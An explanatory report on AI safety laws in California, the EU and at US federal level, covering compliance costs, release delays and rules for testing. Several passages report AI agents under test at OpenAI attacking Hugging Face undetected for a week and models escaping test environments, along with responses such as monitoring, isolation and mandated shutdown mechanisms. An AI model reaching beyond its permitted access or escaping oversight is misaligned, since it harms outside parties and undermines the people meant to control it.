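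Both laws allow for updates. SB 53 requires California's technology department to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year from 2027, and the European Commission can adjust the EU threshold or designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. Company frameworks avoid the problem by measuring models' abilities directly, but that requires tests that remain hard enough as models improve and a company willing to report inconvenient results.

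### Costs, delays and reassurance

Opponents of these laws predict heavy compliance costs, but nobody seems to have measured them. SB 53 exempts smaller companies from its heaviest duties, and large ones already had safety frameworks before the law required them, so the additional cost is probably small compared with the cost of training a leading model. OpenAI has asked for a stricter SB 53, which suggests that it can afford to comply with the current version, though a large company may also support rules because its smaller rivals would find them harder to follow.

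Companies have delayed AI releases in Europe, but the best-known cases do not involve the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Apple held back AI features in the EU in 2024, citing the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. Meta withheld a model that year and complained of unpredictable regulation, at a time when its main dispute with European regulators was over data protection. Both decisions came before the AI Act's duties applied, and no study has isolated delays caused by those duties. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam predicts that orders to stop using a system until it complies will threaten companies more than fines will.

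There is better evidence that published documents can reassure people without showing that a company is safe. OpenAI had a detailed framework when its agents attacked Hugging Face, but it did not notice the attack for a week. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but not to pass an outside audit. Bonta calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive in his suit, so a court may have to decide how far the company's statements departed from its practice. Even if he wins, the case would not show that anyone took fewer precautions because of those statements.

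### Rules that reach into testing

In 2026, AI agents that companies were testing reached outside systems, which exposed a gap in rules that focused mainly on public release. SB 53 already covered part of this gap by requiring large developers to assess the risks of using models internally, but the state received only summaries of the companies' own assessments.

OpenAI changed its practice first, adding monitoring of its agents and isolating its test environments more strictly. On 28 August it restarted a large training run under new requirements. These changes address the failure directly, but the evidence that they work comes from the company.

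The European Commission has interpreted its existing rules broadly to cover models that escape during testing. One official said that the Commission would not apply the AI Act during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model got out and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. If a court agreed, the Commission would need new legislation before it could punish a developer for an escape during testing.

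OpenAI called for California's SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, including for conduct that could bypass another company's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, another California bill, two years earlier. In 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

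On 18 November Newsom released recommendations that are not yet law but go much further. The state would set baseline standards in place of the companies' own and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would report more kinds of incident and keep a tested way to shut down their models, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

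The federal government has chosen voluntary measures. In late September President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, and Trump has tried to block state AI safety laws by executive order, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. New York's law, which resembles SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027, the day California's first incident report is due.
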